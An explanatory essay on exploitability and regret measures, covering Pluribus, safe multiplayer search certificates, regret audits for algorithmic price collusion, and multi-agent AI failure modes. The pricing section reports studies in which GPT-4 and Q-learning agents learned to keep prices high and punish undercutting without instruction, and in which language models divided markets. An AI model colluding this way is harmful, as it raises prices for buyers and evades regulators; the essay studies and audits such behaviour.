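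Even an exploiter with ample resources would provide only a lower bound on Pluribus's exploitability. Research on two-player no-limit hold'em shows that a failed attempt to exploit a bot can be weak evidence that it is unexploitable. One method, local best response, uses the opponent's action probabilities to work out which hands the opponent is likely to hold. It then picks the best action from a short list, assuming that nobody will bet again. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) notes that the method plays legal poker, so it can't win more on average than the worst-case opponent would.

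*DeepStack* (2017) reports that older programs from the annual computer poker competition lost four times as much to this method as they would have by folding every hand. But the method lost more than 350 mbb per hand to DeepStack, which, like Pluribus, searches during play.

This result is very weak evidence of how exploitable DeepStack is. If the players swapped seats, an opponent who copied DeepStack's strategy would break even on average, so a best response must do at least that well. Local best response therefore fell at least 350 mbb short of a best response. *DeepStack* leaves open whether the program is much less exploitable or whether finding its weaknesses takes a more sophisticated method.

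*Approximate exploitability* suggests recording how much training an exploiter needs before it starts to win, as well as how much it eventually wins. For Pluribus, this would help estimate the effort an attacker would need.

### The Lemonade Stand Game

Even a proof that six copies of Pluribus have a NashConv of zero would not show how well one copy would do against five human players.

Brown and Sandholm explain why with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. In equilibrium, the players are equally spaced. Three players on a clock face, for example, could stand at 12, 4 and 8, at 3, 7 and 11, or in any other arrangement with four hours between neighbours.

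If each player works out an equilibrium separately, they will probably choose different ones. Player 1 might go to 12 as part of the first arrangement, player 2 to 7 as part of the second, and player 3 to 1 as part of the arrangement 5, 9 and 1. Players 1 and 3 would then be only one hour apart. Player 1 could move to 10 and be three hours from the nearest neighbour, even though 12 was an equilibrium choice.

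The difficulty also arises in poker, where players don't have to spread out around a ring. In three-player Kuhn poker, player 2 can shift profit from player 1 to player 3 while every strategy profile along the way remains an equilibrium. The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not rule out an opponent similarly shifting profit away from Pluribus at a six-player table.

Brown and Sandholm concluded that "our goal should not be a specific game-theoretic solution concept" and aimed instead for a program that consistently beats people, including elite professionals. This was reasonable for a poker program, because no known alternative to Nash equilibrium solves the problem either. But it made success depend on the opponents, so a program can meet this goal and still have a weakness that none of the professionals found.

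### How strong is the evidence from play?

The best argument in Pluribus's favour is that skilled professionals with money at stake tried to beat it. Facebook AI notes that the matches ran over several days and thousands of hands, which gave the professionals time to look for weaknesses and adapt. They knew which player was Pluribus and could follow how each opponent played from one day to the next.

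AI players in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top humans at first, but the humans later learned how to win. Brown and Sandholm suggest that this may have happened because the training methods weren't guaranteed to find an equilibrium. Pluribus's training method has no such guarantee in six-player poker either, so humans might have learned to beat it in a longer match.

Finding weaknesses was also harder for the professionals than the number of hands suggests. The most active player in the first match played 9,121 hands, and that player's result still had a standard error of 86 mbb after a modest correction for luck. A professional who had found a tactic worth 50 mbb per hand couldn't have told from the results whether it was working. The players also didn't learn their corrected win rates until the experiment ended. They could still have found weaknesses by studying how Pluribus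 bet and which cards it showed, but a program with access to its probabilities would have a much easier time.

To explain why self-play works well in hold'em, MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players, whether professionals or trained programs, keep to a part of the game that behaves almost like a sum of separate two-player games. If so, their bound on vulnerability would be low for play among such players.

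The evidence comes from strategies the researchers trained for three-player Leduc poker, because hold'em is too large to test directly. Professionals in a six-player no-limit game may differ from Pluribus much more than those strategies differed from each other.

Li and Huang prove that the conjecture also doesn't extend to arbitrary opponents in three-player Kuhn poker. In their example, player 3's strategy is fixed and players 1 and 2 each have two strategies. Player 1's switch from one strategy to the other costs player 3 about 2.67 chips per hand if player 2 uses its first strategy, but gains player 3 about 1.33 chips per hand if player 2 uses its second.

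In a sum of two-player games, the effect of player 1's switch on player 3 couldn't depend on player 2. Here the two effects differ by 4 chips. Four payoffs determine that difference, so any approximation by a sum of two-player games must get at least one of those payoffs wrong by at least 1 chip. MacQueen and Wright's bound on a player's vulnerability would then be at least 2 chips, which is the most anyone can lose in a hand of this game.

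The conjecture is only about play between good players, so this doesn't refute it. It means that even if the conjecture is true, Pluribus could be vulnerable to opponents who play badly in an unusual way or who deliberately work together. Facebook AI acknowledges that its approach may not succeed in every multi-agent setting, and notes that poker gives players limited opportunity to communicate and collude.

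### Safe search with three or more players

In November 2026, Li and Huang proved the first guarantee for search during play when three or more players act independently. It builds on the safe methods for two-player zero-sum games. When play reaches a later part of the game, called a subgame, these methods calculate the opponent's expected payoff under the blueprint for each hand the opponent might hold. They then look for a new strategy that doesn't let the opponent earn more than this with any hand.

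To find a safe strategy for a subgame, the program adds an artificial choice at the start. The opponent can either stop and collect the blueprint payoff or play on against the new strategy. Because any gain by the opponent would be the program's loss, checking that the opponent never does better by playing on is enough to show that the program's exploitability hasn't risen.

With three players, this check can miss the player who is harmed. Li and Huang give a simple example. Player 1 can do nothing or transfer 1 to player 3, who has no choices. The transfer comes out of player 2's payoff if player 2 stays in the game, and out of player 1's if player 2 leaves.

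Under the blueprint, player 1 does nothing and player 2 stays. Everyone receives 0, and nobody can gain by switching alone. Suppose a search changes player 1's strategy to making the transfer, which does not lower player 1's payoff as long as player 2 stays. Player 2 then loses 1 and could avoid the loss by leaving, so the best-response gap rises from 0 to 1.

Checking player 2 alone reveals no problem, because the most player 2 can get against the new strategy is 0, the same as its value under the blueprint. But player 3 now gets 1 more than its value under the blueprint, which is a warning sign. A reliable check therefore has to add up the gains of all the opponents, including those who benefit from a change that harms someone else.

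The artificial choice at the start of the subgame causes another problem. To value it correctly for one opponent, the program must weight each possible deal by how likely all the other players were to reach the subgame with those cards. With three players, each opponent needs a different set of weights, but the standard method uses only one set. In a near-equilibrium of Kuhn poker, this method calculated that opponents could gain as much as 0.74 at some points, although the strategy hadn't changed.

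Li and Huang therefore let the program search however it likes and check the result afterwards. If only one player's strategy has changed, and only inside the subgame, they prove that

new best-response gap ≤ blueprint gap + A + M + Θ + ε.

The four added terms are:

- **A**, the extra payoff that the searching player could have earned in the subgame against the blueprint opponents. If the search collects this payoff, it may come from players who could have avoided the loss.
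- **M**, the total amount by which the opponents' best responses in the subgame earn more than the blueprint promised, weighted by how likely the players are to reach each situation.
- **Θ**, a limit on how much the change can alter the players' total payoff. It is zero in poker unless the house takes a share of the pot.
- **ε**, the part of A that the search failed to collect.

The proof treats the searching player separately from the opponents. The searching player's best-response payoff stays the same because nobody else has changed strategy, so their best-response gain can rise by no more than ε. An opponent's best-response payoff can rise by that opponent's share of M. The opponent's actual payoff can also fall, but in a constant-sum game the other players gain whatever the opponent loses, and the terms A and M limit how much they can gain.

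In the transfer example, M is 1 and the other terms are 0, so the bound is exact. The corresponding bound for NashConv depends only on M and Θ, because A and ε cancel when the players' gains are added. But as in Li and Huang's two-player example, the largest gain can rise while NashConv doesn't. This happened in 66 of the 162 updates they tested in random three-player games, and the reverse never happened.

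### Testing the certificate

Li and Huang tested the method on small poker games, using blueprints of varying quality. They called an update harmful if it raised the best-response gap by more than 0.02 antes, where an ante is what each player puts in at the start. They compared three kinds of search. The simplest replaced the program's strategy in the subgame with a best response to the blueprint opponents. The other two used the artificial choice described above, with either the standard weights or weights similar to those in Pluribus. The table shows how often unchecked updates were harmful:

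| Game | Best response | Standard weights | Pluribus-style weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 3 players | 80% | 29% | 20% |
| Leduc, 3 players | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| Kuhn, 6 players | 100% | 36% | 36% |

Best-response search does the most damage because it maximizes its gain against the blueprint opponents without accounting for how they might respond. Across the games, it was harmful in 12% to 100% of cases. The more careful methods did much better but still failed in over a third of cases with six players.

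With the certificate, the program uses an update only if the bound on the increase is at most 0.02, and otherwise keeps the blueprint. None of the accepted updates was harmful, as the theorem guarantees. With the standard weights, the certificate accepted 86% of updates in Leduc and 41% in three-player Kuhn, so a program can keep many of the improvements from search. With a tolerance of zero, the acceptance rates fall to 47% and 0%.

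In six-player Kuhn poker, the search with standard weights took a median of 170 minutes, and computing the certificate added only 27 seconds. But calculating the best-response gap exactly in the full game took only about 32 seconds, so the certificate saves little time in a game this small.

The certificate is faster to compute than the exact calculation when the subgame is a small part of a larger game. In a separate test, Li and Huang kept the subgame the same size and enlarged the rest of the game. The time for the exact calculation rose from about 2 to 145 milliseconds, while the certificate's stayed at about 2. This makes the certificate more promising for large games, as long as the subgames remain small enough to compute exact best responses.

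### Why it still wouldn't certify Pluribus

Li and Huang write that the certificate could be attached directly to programs such as Pluribus. Their theorem doesn't yet support this, because it requires exact best responses that continue to the end of the game. When Pluribus stops a search early, it considers only four ways of playing the rest of the hand. An opponent's best response might not be one of these four, in which case the certificate would underestimate the harm. Li and Huang describe extending the certificate to depth-limited search as the main open problem.

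Some of Pluribus's searches reach the end of the hand, including all those in the last two betting rounds. But an exact certificate for these searches would have to cover every legal bet the opponents could make, and Pluribus's search includes only a few. For third-round searches, it would also have to distinguish fourth-round hands that the search treats as identical.

Li and Huang also show that after several updates, the total increase in the gap is at most the sum of the separate bounds. Pluribus searches in whatever position it reaches, so its full strategy includes an update for every subgame it might enter. An increase of 0.02 may be acceptable for one update, but a guarantee for the whole strategy would have to account for the increases from all of them.

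Finally, the certificate limits only how much the search can add to the blueprint's gap. If that gap is 0.01 and the search adds at most 0.02, the new gap is at most 0.03. Nobody knows the gap of Pluribus's blueprint. The blueprint came from a simplified game and a training method without a guarantee, and it is too large to check exactly.

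## Can regret tests tell whether pricing algorithms are colluding?

A player's regret can be calculated from a record of past play, whereas nobody can compute how much an opponent could gain against Pluribus. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed using regret to check whether a firm's pricing algorithm is colluding. Large regret in poker means that a player is missing a chance to win more, but in a market it may mean that a seller is deliberately passing up sales because high prices benefit both the seller and its rival.

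### The undercut nobody makes

Take an example from this proposal. Two sellers offer competing products, which cost 0.10 and 0.20 to make. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or buys nothing if both prices are too high. With prices in steps of 0.05, the sellers' average profits per 1,000 buyers are:

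| | Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competitive** | 0.50, 0.55 | 159.5 | 114.2 |
| **Both high** | 0.60, 0.65 | 169.4 | 122.1 |
| **Seller 1 undercuts** | 0.50, 0.65 | 175.5 | 106.3 |
| **Seller 2 undercuts** | 0.60, 0.55 | 150.0 | 129.5 |

The competitive prices are a Nash equilibrium. Both sellers earn more at the high prices, but seller 1 could gain another 6.1 by cutting its price to 0.50, and seller 2 could gain another 7.4 by cutting its price to 0.55. If they keep charging the high prices, these missed gains are their regrets.

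Regret takes the rival's past prices as given. In a real market, seller 2 would notice the price cut and might respond with its own, which would wipe out the gain. A seller who expects this may be right not to undercut, and will have regret in every round. That is why regret can be a sign of collusion. Hartline and colleagues reject an alternative called policy regret, which accounts for rivals' reactions, because sellers could keep prices high and still have no policy regret.

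### Algorithms that learned to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple algorithms would discover such arrangements by themselves. The two sellers used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term profit from each price in each situation. They usually picked the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried others. Each seller chose from 15 prices and could see both prices from the previous round. They had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate.

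A typical run took about 850,000 rounds to settle. By then, the sellers were earning 70% to 90% of the extra profit they could have made by acting as a single monopolist instead of competing.

High prices could mean that the algorithms had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues fixed each trained algorithm's strategy and computed the exact best response to it, taking its future reactions into account. In their main experiment, both sellers were playing best responses in about half of the 1,000 sessions. On average, a seller fell only 0.2% short of the best possible long-term profit.

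They also forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other then cut its own price, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. For example, when both were charging 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to make, the rival cut its price to about 1.54. The best undercut from 1.78 raises profit by 10% for one round, according to the paper's demand formula. But because the rival retaliated, undercutting lowered the seller's long-term profit by 3% to 4%. Price cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

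These sellers could therefore gain almost nothing by switching to a best response in the repeated game, although each could have increased its profit in any single round by undercutting. When the algorithms had no memory of past prices, and so couldn't punish undercutting, their profits were only slightly above the competitive level.

Not everyone accepts this interpretation. Hartline and colleagues cite den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, who found insufficient evidence that the same algorithm systematically learns to collude. They also cite Abada and Lambin, who showed that too little experimentation can produce apparent collusion. Also, few firms could wait hundreds of thousands of rounds for an algorithm to learn.

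Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. The agents saw recent prices and their own sales, and wrote plans for their next turn. The researchers instructed them to maximize long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or that the competitor was also a program.

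The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt told the agents to avoid actions that undermine profitability, while the other reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Neither sounds like an instruction to fix prices, so a regulator would have trouble telling from the wording which one was harmful.

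The agents may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences in their plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the agents' plans with a warning about price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the main results also hold for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort.

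Dividing up a market is also a concern. *Institutional AI* (2026) sets out to replicate an experiment in which language models ran firms that chose how much of several goods to produce. The firms divided the market by specializing, again without communicating directly.

### From sales records to a verdict

The proposed audit uses swap regret, which Hartline and colleagues call calibrated regret. This is the gain a seller would have made by replacing each price it charged with the best alternative. In every round, the seller has to record its price, its sales and the probability its algorithm gave to each possible price. The auditor doesn't need to know what the rivals charged.

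The probabilities help the auditor estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. Suppose the algorithm randomly charges 0.50 in a tenth of rounds, and 40% of buyers buy at that price. The auditor multiplies the sales in those rounds by ten and counts the other rounds as zero. The average over all rounds is then the correct 40%, although the estimate for any single round is far off.

A test based on external regret would miss some collusion, because it compares a seller's earnings only with what one fixed price would have earned over all rounds. Suppose seller 1 can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also seller 2's price. Seller 1 earns 178.0 per 1,000 buyers, while the best single price would have earned 177.3, so it has no external regret. But it could have earned another 13 per 1,000 buyers by charging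 0.60 instead of 0.66, and swap regret includes this gain.

The auditor adds a margin of error to the estimated regret and passes the seller if the total is at most twice a target level. If every seller's swap regret goes to zero, the sellers' prices approach a correlated equilibrium, which Hartline and colleagues regard as competitive.

A pass means that the seller's prices were close to best responses for some plausible cost. It doesn't prove that there was no agreement. It also applies only to the seller's actual record, so a program that randomly selects whether to collude can pass if it happens not to.

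Failing a regret test doesn't prove collusion either, because a badly designed algorithm can also have high regret. Hartline and colleagues think it is reasonable to fail such algorithms anyway, since sellers can easily get better ones.

### How much data does the audit need?

The proposal proves that the audit is reliable if the number of rounds is at least

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄ / r)² × (1/π + 1)²,

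where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ the highest price, r the target regret, π the lowest probability the algorithm gives to any price, and α the accepted chance of error.

In the two-seller example, suppose there are 19 prices, from 0.05 to 0.95. Seller 1's regret at the high prices is about 0.006 per buyer, so detecting it requires a target of about 0.003. If the algorithm gives every price a probability of at least 1% and the accepted chance of error is 5%, the formula requires about seven trillion rounds. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case, but GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 rounds.

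Charging each of the 19 prices at least 1% of the time also means setting prices at random in 19% of rounds. This costs the seller money and can add to its regret.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes the requirement that the seller try every price. For an untried price, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the data. Since raising a price can't increase sales, this is the sales estimate for the nearest lower price the seller tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought.

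This puts the burden of proof on the seller. If seller 1 always charged the competitive price of 0.50, it would fail because, as far as the auditor could tell, every buyer might have bought at 0.45, which would have earned 350 per 1,000 buyers instead of 159.5. Sellers therefore still have to experiment with prices. The 2025 paper proves that no audit can be more lenient than this and still reliably fail sellers with lasting regret. It acknowledges that the audit needs a lot of data and suggests using it in online markets with very frequent sales.

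### Costs the auditor cannot see

The auditor may not know a seller's costs, so the audit uses whichever cost in a plausible range gives the lowest regret. A colluding seller can therefore pass. When seller 2 charges 0.65, seller 1's price of 0.60 is too high for its true cost of 0.10. But if its cost were 0.25, no other price in steps of 0.05 would earn more, and its regret would be zero.

Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation where these two sellers both used Q-learning. After a million rounds, the sellers usually charged 0.60 and 0.65. Seller 1's estimated regret was 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.30. With a pass mark of 0.006, seller 1 would pass if the regulator considered a cost of 0.30 plausible.

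That comparison leaves out the audit's margin of error. At 95% confidence, the margin would be about 150 for this simulation, where no price exceeds 0.95, so every seller would fail whether or not it colluded.

The 2025 paper suggests that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable for the market. Companies that supply pricing software could also be required to log the costs their customers enter. But for sellers who set their own prices, the test's reliability is limited by how well the regulator knows their costs.

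### High prices without threats

A different objection is that prices can rise even if one seller has no swap regret and neither threatens the other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a market where production is free and the cheaper seller gets every buyer. The highest possible price is 1, which buyers will pay if they have to. If prices move in steps of 0.01, no equilibrium price is above 0.02.

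Suppose one seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. Its rival ignores the learner and draws a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 in every round. If the learner charges p, it sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so the learner settles there and earns 0.25. The rival undercuts it half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and so earns 0.125 per round. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price.

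The learner has no reason to set a lower price, because the rival's price is often high and the learner can't predict when. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that average prices stay well above the competitive level whenever the rival earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. The learner also gets a substantial share of the profit.

The rival can do better by setting the probability that its price is at least p to 0.37/p, for every p from 0.37 to 1. The learner then earns about 0.37 at any price in that range, and the rival can make a price near 1 slightly more attractive with a small adjustment. The learner then charges almost the monopoly price and sells 37% of the time. The rival makes the other sales at an average price of about 0.58, and also earns 0.37. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, which matches the paper's numerical results.

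If the learner has no swap regret and the rival chooses its fixed distribution well, neither seller can gain more than negligibly by switching to any other algorithm. Calvano and colleagues distinguish collusion, which involves rewards and punishments, from high prices caused by a failure to optimize. Here, neither seller punishes the other or fails to optimize.

### How to exploit a learner

This result builds on *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019), which studies how best to play against someone who uses a no-regret algorithm. One option is to keep playing the same mixed strategy. The learner will eventually play a best response to it almost all the time, so the other player can choose the strategy that gives it the highest payoff against the learner's best response. That payoff is called the Stackelberg value. It is never lower than the player's payoff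 in a Nash equilibrium and is often higher. The rival in the pricing game uses the same approach.

Deng and colleagues prove that a player can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner, under mild conditions. If the learner has no swap regret, the player cannot do better over the long run. But many common algorithms mainly choose whichever action would have earned the most so far, and a player can sometimes exploit them further by changing strategy partway through.

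In their example, the optimizer chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. The optimizer's payoff comes first, and the 0.01 stands for a small positive number:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, the learner's totals for Left, Middle and Right after the first half are 5, −500 and 0, so it has learned to play Left. About five rounds of Bottom wipe out Left's lead, and the learner switches to Right. Middle is now the best reply, but its total doesn't catch up with Right's until the end of the game. The optimizer earns 2 in nearly every round of the second half, averaging about 1 over the whole game.

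The learner has almost no external regret, because no single column would have done noticeably better over all 1,000 rounds. But its swap regret is large, because it would have earned 1 more in each of roughly 495 rounds by playing Middle instead of Right.

The 2025 paper on the audit adapts this idea to a pricing game. One seller manipulates the other into charging high prices in a substantial share of rounds. Both earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet neither has lasting external regret, so an audit based on external regret would pass both. The danger comes from the manipulation as well as the type of algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that in their simple market, prices become competitive if both sellers use these common algorithms.

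### Which seller fails the audit?

Hartline and colleagues reply that their audit would catch the rival in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. In the example where buyers pay 0.74 on average, the learner charges about 0.98. If the rival had charged 0.97 in every round, it would have made every sale and earned 0.97 instead of 0.37, so its regret is about 0.6. More generally, prices can't stay above the competitive level if both sellers have no swap regret.

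This answers the objection only if the audit covers every seller that can affect the price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also stress that both sellers must meet the condition. If the law applied only to sellers using learning algorithms, a rival that drew its prices from a fixed probability distribution might escape it.

The answer also makes it harder to say what the rival, which fails the audit, did wrong. If it charged 0.97 every time, the learner would soon undercut it, so the rival is already doing about as well as it can in the long run. Hartline and colleagues say that optimizing is not collusion, but their audit counts only the best reply to the prices actually charged. The learner passes the audit while sharing in the profits from high prices.

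### What the law asks for

US courts generally require evidence of an agreement, not just high prices. In 1993, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement, as "not in itself unlawful". One difficulty is finding a remedy. In 1988, Judge Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. A regret audit would partly answer his question, because it sets a standard that a firm can meet whatever its competitors do.

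So far, enforcement has been easier when competitors share pricing software. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that the software let them share confidential information and align their rents. San Francisco went further and banned algorithmic rent-setting.

Officials also expect companies to understand the tools they use. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." This expectation falls far short of requiring a numerical test. When Hartline and colleagues reviewed possible regulations in January 2025, the San Francisco ban was in force, but their audit was only a proposal.

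## What do these metrics miss when many AI agents interact?

Suppose 100 AI agents share a server that slows down under heavy use. Each agent can use it freely or hold back. Using it freely raises an agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers the payoff of each other agent by 0.1. Each agent does better by using the server freely whatever the others do, so the only Nash equilibrium is for all of them to use it freely. Each then receives 1 − 99 × 0.1 = −8.9, whereas each would receive 0 if they all held back.

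| | Everyone takes | Everyone restrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff per agent** | −8.9 | 0 |
| **NashConv** | 0 | 100 |
| **Best-response gap** | 0 | 1 |
| **Vulnerability of each agent** | 0 | 9.9 |
| **Coalition exploitability** | 8.9 | 1 |

NashConv is 0 when every agent takes, although that outcome has the lowest total payoff in the game, so a low gap is not evidence that an outcome is good. A shared signal wouldn't change this, because any agent told to restrain itself would gain 1 by disobeying, so the CE and CCE gaps are also 0 only when everyone takes. Vulnerability is no better a guide, because once the others are all taking, they can do no further harm.

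Coalition exploitability is the only gap measure in the table that gives restraint a better score than taking. This is because it measures what groups could gain by switching together, and if all 100 takers stopped, each would gain 8.9. It is easy to calculate here only because the agents are identical.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where they ought to compete. The shared server is a case of conflict, and its gap is zero. Colluding sellers have a large gap because each is passing up a profitable price cut. Agents that have learned incompatible conventions can also have a large gap. A high NashConv can therefore come from welcome restraint, price-fixing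 or miscoordination.

The gap can also be zero when agents miscoordinate, if they settle on the worse of two equilibria. *DICE* (2026), which is about groups of language models, points out that if agents keep doing this, their total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even though they are in equilibrium in every round.

### A new road that slows everyone down

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, measured regret in a traffic game with the same conflict between equilibrium and welfare. Eighteen GPT-4o agents chose routes in each of 40 rounds. At first they had two routes, each with one stretch that has a fixed cost of 210 and another whose cost to each agent is 10 times the number of agents using it. If nine agents take each route, each agent's total cost is 300.

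In another version of the game, a free bridge joins the two congested stretches, so agents can avoid both fixed costs. If all 18 agents use the bridge, each has a cost of 180 + 180 = 360. Going back to an old route would raise an agent's cost to 390, so nobody switches. The extra road therefore raises everyone's cost by 60, which is known as Braess's paradox. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* concludes that if selfish learners do worse after a designer gives them more actions, this doesn't necessarily mean their training failed, because they may have found the equilibrium of a different game.

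If all the agents had ignored the bridge, each would still have had a cost of 300, but any one of them could have cut its cost to 190 by crossing it. NashConv would be 18 × 110 = 1,980, compared with 0 when everyone crosses the bridge and has a higher cost.

The researchers varied what the agents could see of earlier rounds. When each agent had a summary of its own choices and regrets, an average of 17.7 of the 18 used the bridge. When each had a full transcript with its own payoffs and everyone's choices, an average of only 4.7 did. In an earlier experiment with people, the average was 14.8. Summaries brought regret in this game close to zero, but payoffs were generally lower than with full transcripts.

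Regret here was how much an agent could have saved by changing route while the others kept theirs, averaged over the agents, which equals NashConv divided by 18. The summaries clearly lowered regret. This was an improvement in one sense, since Goodyear and colleagues wanted to know how closely the agents' play matched equilibrium. But the agents were worse off, which readers could tell only because the paper also reported payoffs.

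### Adding up gains in a large population

NashConv grows with the number of agents even if each agent's incentives stay the same. If 100 agents show restraint and each could gain 1 by abandoning it, NashConv is 100. With 1,000 such agents, it is 1,000. Dividing by the number of agents removes this effect but hides how the gains are distributed. The mean gain is 0.01 if one agent in 1,000 could gain 10 and the rest nothing, and also if every agent could gain 0.01. NashConv is the same in both cases too, but the largest gain is 10 in the first and 0.01 in the second.

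For very large populations, researchers often use mean-field games, which replace the individual opponents with a distribution describing how the whole population behaves. A survey, *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022), defines the exploitability of a policy π as

[ max over π′ of J(π′, μ) ] − J(π, μ),

where μ is the population's behaviour when everyone uses π, and J(π′, μ) is what a single agent earns by using π′ in that population. One agent is too small a part of the population to affect μ, so μ stays fixed while the agent looks for something better. The calculation requires only one best policy, however many agents there are.

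In the server example, suppose every agent takes with probability q. On average, an agent earns q from its own choices and loses 9.9q from the others' choices. It would earn 1 instead of q by always taking, so the exploitability is 1 − q. The mean best-response gain among the 100 agents is also 1 − q.

In most games the two figures don't match so exactly, but the gap between them shrinks as the population grows. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that if enough agents use a policy, none of them can gain more by deviating than the policy's mean-field exploitability plus an arbitrarily small amount. *Risk-averse mean field games* (2023) gives the reverse bound, in which mean-field exploitability is at most the average exploitability across the finite game's players plus a small error. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation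 for Multi-Player Games* (2025) covers populations with several types of agent, but its overall figure is again an average, so a small group with a lot to gain could go unnoticed.

The approximation also needs a game in which it matters how many agents choose each action, but not which agents do. That is reasonable for commuters, but much less so for a market with one dominant buyer. It also assumes that agents change their behaviour one at a time, which is unrealistic if thousands of them run the same model.

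### Copies of one model

In the traffic game without the bridge, suppose 17 agents are on one route and one is on the other. Each of the 17 pays 380 and could save 150 by switching alone. But if they are copies of one model and all reason the same way, all 17 switch, and each pays 390.

The GPT-4o agents with full transcripts often crowded together like this. Averaged over all rounds and runs, they split almost exactly nine and nine, but in a typical round only about 15% of them were on the emptier route. When the agents were given summaries instead, about 40% were on the emptier route in a typical round.

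Shaki, Hartman and colleagues argue in *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) that when many people or programs take instructions from a few AI models, the real players are the models' providers. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between randomly paired clients of two providers. Each client loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 5. One provider advises 90% of the clients and the other 10%, and each wants the best average result for its own clients.

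The only equilibrium between the providers is for the large one to tell its clients to cooperate and the small one to tell its clients to defect. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so they lose only 2.3 on average. The small provider's clients mostly meet cooperators and lose 0.4. Whether this outcome looks stable depends on who is allowed to deviate:

| | Gain to one client of the large provider from switching alone | Average gain to those clients if they all switch |
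|---|---|---|
| **Large provider's clients cooperate, the others defect** | 1.9 | None |
| **Everyone defects** | 0 | 1.7 |

NashConv calculated over clients would identify universal defection as the stable outcome, even though the large provider would want to leave it. Likewise, in the server example, if one provider controls 50 of the 100 agents and every agent is taking, it can raise its agents' payoffs by 3.9 each by having all 50 stop. Any provider with more than 11 agents would gain by stopping all of them.

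Shaki and colleagues describe possible future deployments, not current ones. They assume that clients follow instructions and that providers optimize for their clients' total payoff. Without that optimization, copies of a model may coordinate well or badly.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu et al., 2026) tested this by telling 13 language models that the other players were running the same model. The copies played once and couldn't communicate. A score of 0 means the copies did as well as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 means they got the best possible joint result. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game, but several small open-weight models scored below −0.5 when the two copies had to choose different actions. This is unsurprising, because two copies that reason identically have no way to decide which of them should do what.

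In games between teams with four to six agents in total and three actions per agent, most models did worse than the equilibrium in nearly every kind of game. That test left out the two strongest models because of cost. A high score here can also come with a large gap. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a pair can beat the equilibrium only if at least one player cooperates, and that player would gain by defecting.

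When the agents are copies of one another, a more sensible test would change all of them at once and measure their combined gain. A more ambitious proposal, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), gives a mathematical account of agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Such agents can reason about others running similar algorithms, which leads to different definitions of equilibrium.

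### Agents that remember and adapt

A best-response gain depends on whether the calculation fixes the other players' actions or the rules they use to choose them. Suppose the 100 agents use the server every day, and each restrains itself until somebody takes, after which they all take forever. If the others' actions for one day are fixed, each agent can gain 1 by taking. But if their rules are fixed, an agent that takes today gains 1 and then loses 8.9 every day afterwards. In that case, as long as the agents care enough about later days, nobody gains by taking, and NashConv is 0.

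For agents with memory, the better test is therefore to treat the whole rule as the strategy, as it was for the pricing algorithms that punished undercutting. But a zero gap is then even less informative about the outcome, because everyone taking every day is also an equilibrium. Shaki and colleagues prove that providers who interact repeatedly can approximately sustain any feasible set of payoffs that gives each provider more than it can secure alone.

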